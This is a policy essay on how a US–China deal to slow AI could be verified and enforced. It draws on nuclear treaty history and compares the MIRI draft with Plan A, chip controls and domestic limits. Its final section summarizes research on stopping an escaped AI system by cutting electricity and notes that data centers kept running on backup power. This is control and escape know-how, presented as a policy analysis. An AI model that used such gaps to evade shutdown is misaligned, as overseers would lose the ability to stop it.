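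### From a suspicion to a penalty

Negotiators have to define what counts as a breach before anyone can allege one. A late report should not have the same consequences as a secret training run. Panda explains that refusing an inspection is itself noncompliance under nuclear safeguards. An AI treaty would need the same rule, because everyone can see a refusal but it may be impossible to prove what work it hid.

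Rivals also need a procedure for resolving false alarms. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty capping underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. In the 1980s the American government said, based on distant seismograph readings, that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the cap. Many seismologists disagreed, because the rock under the main Soviet test site carried shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, so an explosion of the same size looked larger. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion from close by. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990, 16 years after signing it.

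A cap in FLOP would invite the same kind of dispute, because power readings and chip counts give only estimates. Rivals could reduce this risk by testing their instruments together before either accuses the other. Panda proposes an exchange between verification experts and urges them to do the technical work even while a treaty looks unlikely. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, join industry in a consortium to build and test the tools.

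Uppsala University (2026) describes an "AI Treaty Organization" in which automatic triggers flag anomalies during continuous monitoring and inspectors then visit the site. The triggers would need careful tuning, because current probes on 10,000 chips might raise about 27,000 false alarms a day. Unlike the Soviet test directors, an honest operator that kept its data can repeat a disputed job in front of both sides and show that the result matches the hash in the log.

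If the alarm turns out to be real, the nuclear system responds slowly. The IAEA's board finds a state in noncompliance and reports it to the UN Security Council. Iran's undeclared sites became public in 2002, the board made its finding in 2005, and the council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, as estimated, the same chips would become more than a thousand times as effective over those four years. The United States and China can also each veto sanctions against themselves.

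Between equally powerful states, the usual penalty for breaking a treaty is that the other side stops keeping it. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty in 2014 and left it in 2019. Sometimes the violator corrects the breach instead. The Soviet Union admitted in 1989 that a radar near Krasnoyarsk violated the 1972 treaty on missile defenses, and later dismantled it. For AI, the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that computing power is "excludable", so an enforcer could withhold chips from a state that cheats. This would hurt most countries badly but matter less to one that makes its own chips.

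### Enforcement in the MIRI draft and in Plan A

The two most detailed proposals for a deal between the United States and China address similar fears by nearly opposite means. The MIRI draft would stop progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a story in which the two countries make a deal in 2029, publish all AI research and let dozens of companies advance slowly, with superintelligence arriving in 2040. *AI 2040* recommends the deal but does not predict that it will happen. The figures for chip tracking and timing below come from *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary of the plan.

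| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Who governs | An Executive Council that starts with the United States and China | A joint US–China regime |
| AI research | Bans the dangerous kinds | Makes all of it public |
| Hidden chips | Intelligence agencies, police and short-notice inspections find them | Tracks 98.5% of chips, at audited sites |
| Time to build tools | Can start with existing means, in stages | One to two years |
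| Pressure on a cheater | Sanctions, visa bans, export controls, then disruption of the project | Each side can destroy the other's computing |

MIRI assumes that frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips and that governments working together can locate them. Its draft agreement could take effect before monitoring tools improve, because operators must switch off any chips that nobody can monitor well enough. The penalties are more convincing against a small country than against the founders, the US and China, because neither can be outvoted on a two-member council and sanctions between the world's two largest economies would hurt both. The draft still has to cover other countries, because MIRI estimates that a US–China deal without global enforcement would last only until the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years. MIRI acknowledges that the agreement would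 mean giving up the American lead and useful AI, risking leaked secrets, and creating some openings for authoritarian rule.

Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" in place of sanctions. Each country would put its newest data centers where the other could attack them, so a government that broke the deal would expect to lose the machines it needed to benefit from breaking it. This threat works between equally powerful countries and requires no council vote. But a false alarm could lead to an attack, so calibrating the monitoring instruments matters far more than it would if the penalty were a fine.

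The missing 1.5% of chips would be about 60,000 of those Nvidia shipped in 2023 alone, enough for a cheater to reach MIRI's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in half a day. A cap on single training runs would do little to stop such a group. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) focuses less on single runs than on who reaches superintelligence first, and the missing chips seem to matter less there. It estimates that a tenfold cut in research computing makes AI's self-improvement about 6 times slower, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. If the same rule held for larger cuts, a project with 1.5% of the world's chips would progress about 26 times more slowly than one with all of them.

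That reassurance is limited, because under Plan A a hidden project could read everyone else's research and might steal their models. Larsen says the team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains quite uncertain. According to the summary, the plan also has a window of only about ten years before untrackable computing becomes feasible.

Larsen also reports an objection from Tom Davidson, who calls the extra computing in Plan A "dry tinder". The plan lets companies build many more chips but forbids using them for the research that matters most. If the deal collapsed, companies could quickly switch the chips to that research, and progress might be faster than if there had been no deal. This is a serious weakness, and the company-level plans that move computing from research to customers share it. One fix is to limit the number of chips, as older treaties limited missiles. Larsen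 thinks this might also be easier to enforce.

### Companies, governments and critics in 2026

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible. Their most prominent employer, Amodei (2026), went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer and that work on preventing its risks needed time to keep up. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators on their premises, and the government could block dangerous training. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, also said that Anthropic had delayed training its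 next model by at least six weeks.

The proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that a leading company is asking for rules that it can afford but its smaller competitors cannot. This has some merit where rules impose fixed costs, such as paperwork and auditors. It is weaker against the waiting period, which would mainly hold back whoever has the strongest model.

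In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) distrusts Amodei's position for a similar reason but draws the opposite conclusion. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and argues that someone outside the industry should therefore set the pace and that the law should be stricter with the whole industry.

In Congress, the proposed SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's list. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for harm that their models do to others without being told to, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Voters may be more willing than Congress to slow AI. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely,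 2026) cites an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly.

Britain is trying to start with principles. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Many countries could sign such a text because it sets no numerical limits, but that would also leave inspectors little to measure.

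Other critics think the whole effort is misdirected. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how slowly people and organizations change than on what AI can do, and that society's resilience is the most neglected defense. A government can patch software, prepare hospitals and protect elections without asking a rival's permission or inspecting anyone's chips. That is a great practical advantage over a treaty, though governments can pursue both. Resilience offers less protection against the danger that worries MIRI most, a system its makers cannot control, because society may not get a second chance to adapt. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) observe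 that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI. That is a reason to slow down, but it also raises the question of how well those governments would run an inspection system.

### Objections to control features in chips

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had a "backdoor", a hidden way for outsiders to get in. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, reducing its performance to meet American export rules. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips. The Chip Security Act had thus given Beijing a reason to suspect the chips it was allowed to buy. A commentary from Fudan University raises the related concern that Washington might demand to monitor how even a batch of 1,000 exported chips is used throughout its life.

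Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they do not have kill switches either, and should not. He argued that any built-in means of remote control is a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states would try to exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found flaws. The security argument is sound, though Nvidia also has a commercial reason to make it, since few foreign customers would buy a chip that Washington could switch off.

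Two further fears are that chips that report on their work could become surveillance tools, and that whoever writes the rules for the world's chips would hold enormous power over everyone who depends on them.

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse address both fears with flexHEGs, which would have an open design and jointly controlled rules and would not have to report a chip's work to anyone. States that accept limits could get subsidized access to the best models as a reward.

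These replies answer the fear of one government's control better than they answer Reber's objection. An attacker who found a flaw in a jointly controlled off-switch could still turn off every chip at once. When there are only two serious rivals, joint control also requires both to sign any change, so either can block the repair of a bad rule. Chips that only report avoid the worst of these problems, as do separate monitoring devices of the kind Harack and colleagues favor, which each side can build, inspect and unplug.

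### Limits at home first

A government could also begin with its own companies. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require American companies to slow down today with almost no preparation, although preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. Besides pauses and caps on research, they suggest a limit on risk, such as less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors. They consider a risk limit the best rule in principle, but also the easiest for a malicious or incompetent government to abuse, because assessing the risk is subjective.

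An obvious objection to an American pause is that China would catch up, and MIRI estimates that the nearest Chinese company might do so in about six months. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American frontier development would also slow China, because Chinese companies learn from American models' outputs and would have worse models and algorithms to steal. *America First* suggests that the United States could set the pace of frontier development alone, since it is the only country that can produce a frontier model.

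Both sides can be partly right. China could close most of the gap by copying and then have little left to copy. After that, the American lead would depend on how fast Chinese companies advance on their own, which outsiders don't know well. A short or moderate American slowdown therefore looks much less risky than an open-ended one, and a law could let the limits lapse if China came too close.

Domestic limits would also produce things a treaty needs, such as trained auditors and reliable records of compute use. A government that cannot say how its own companies use their chips can give a rival little evidence that it is complying.

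Enforcing limits would also require the power to act on what auditors found. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) asked what would happen if the United States had to stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity. They found that neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and lawfully, and that the realistic route is through the courts. In two recent events, data centers that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. They write that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and leave out how anyone would carry out the decision.
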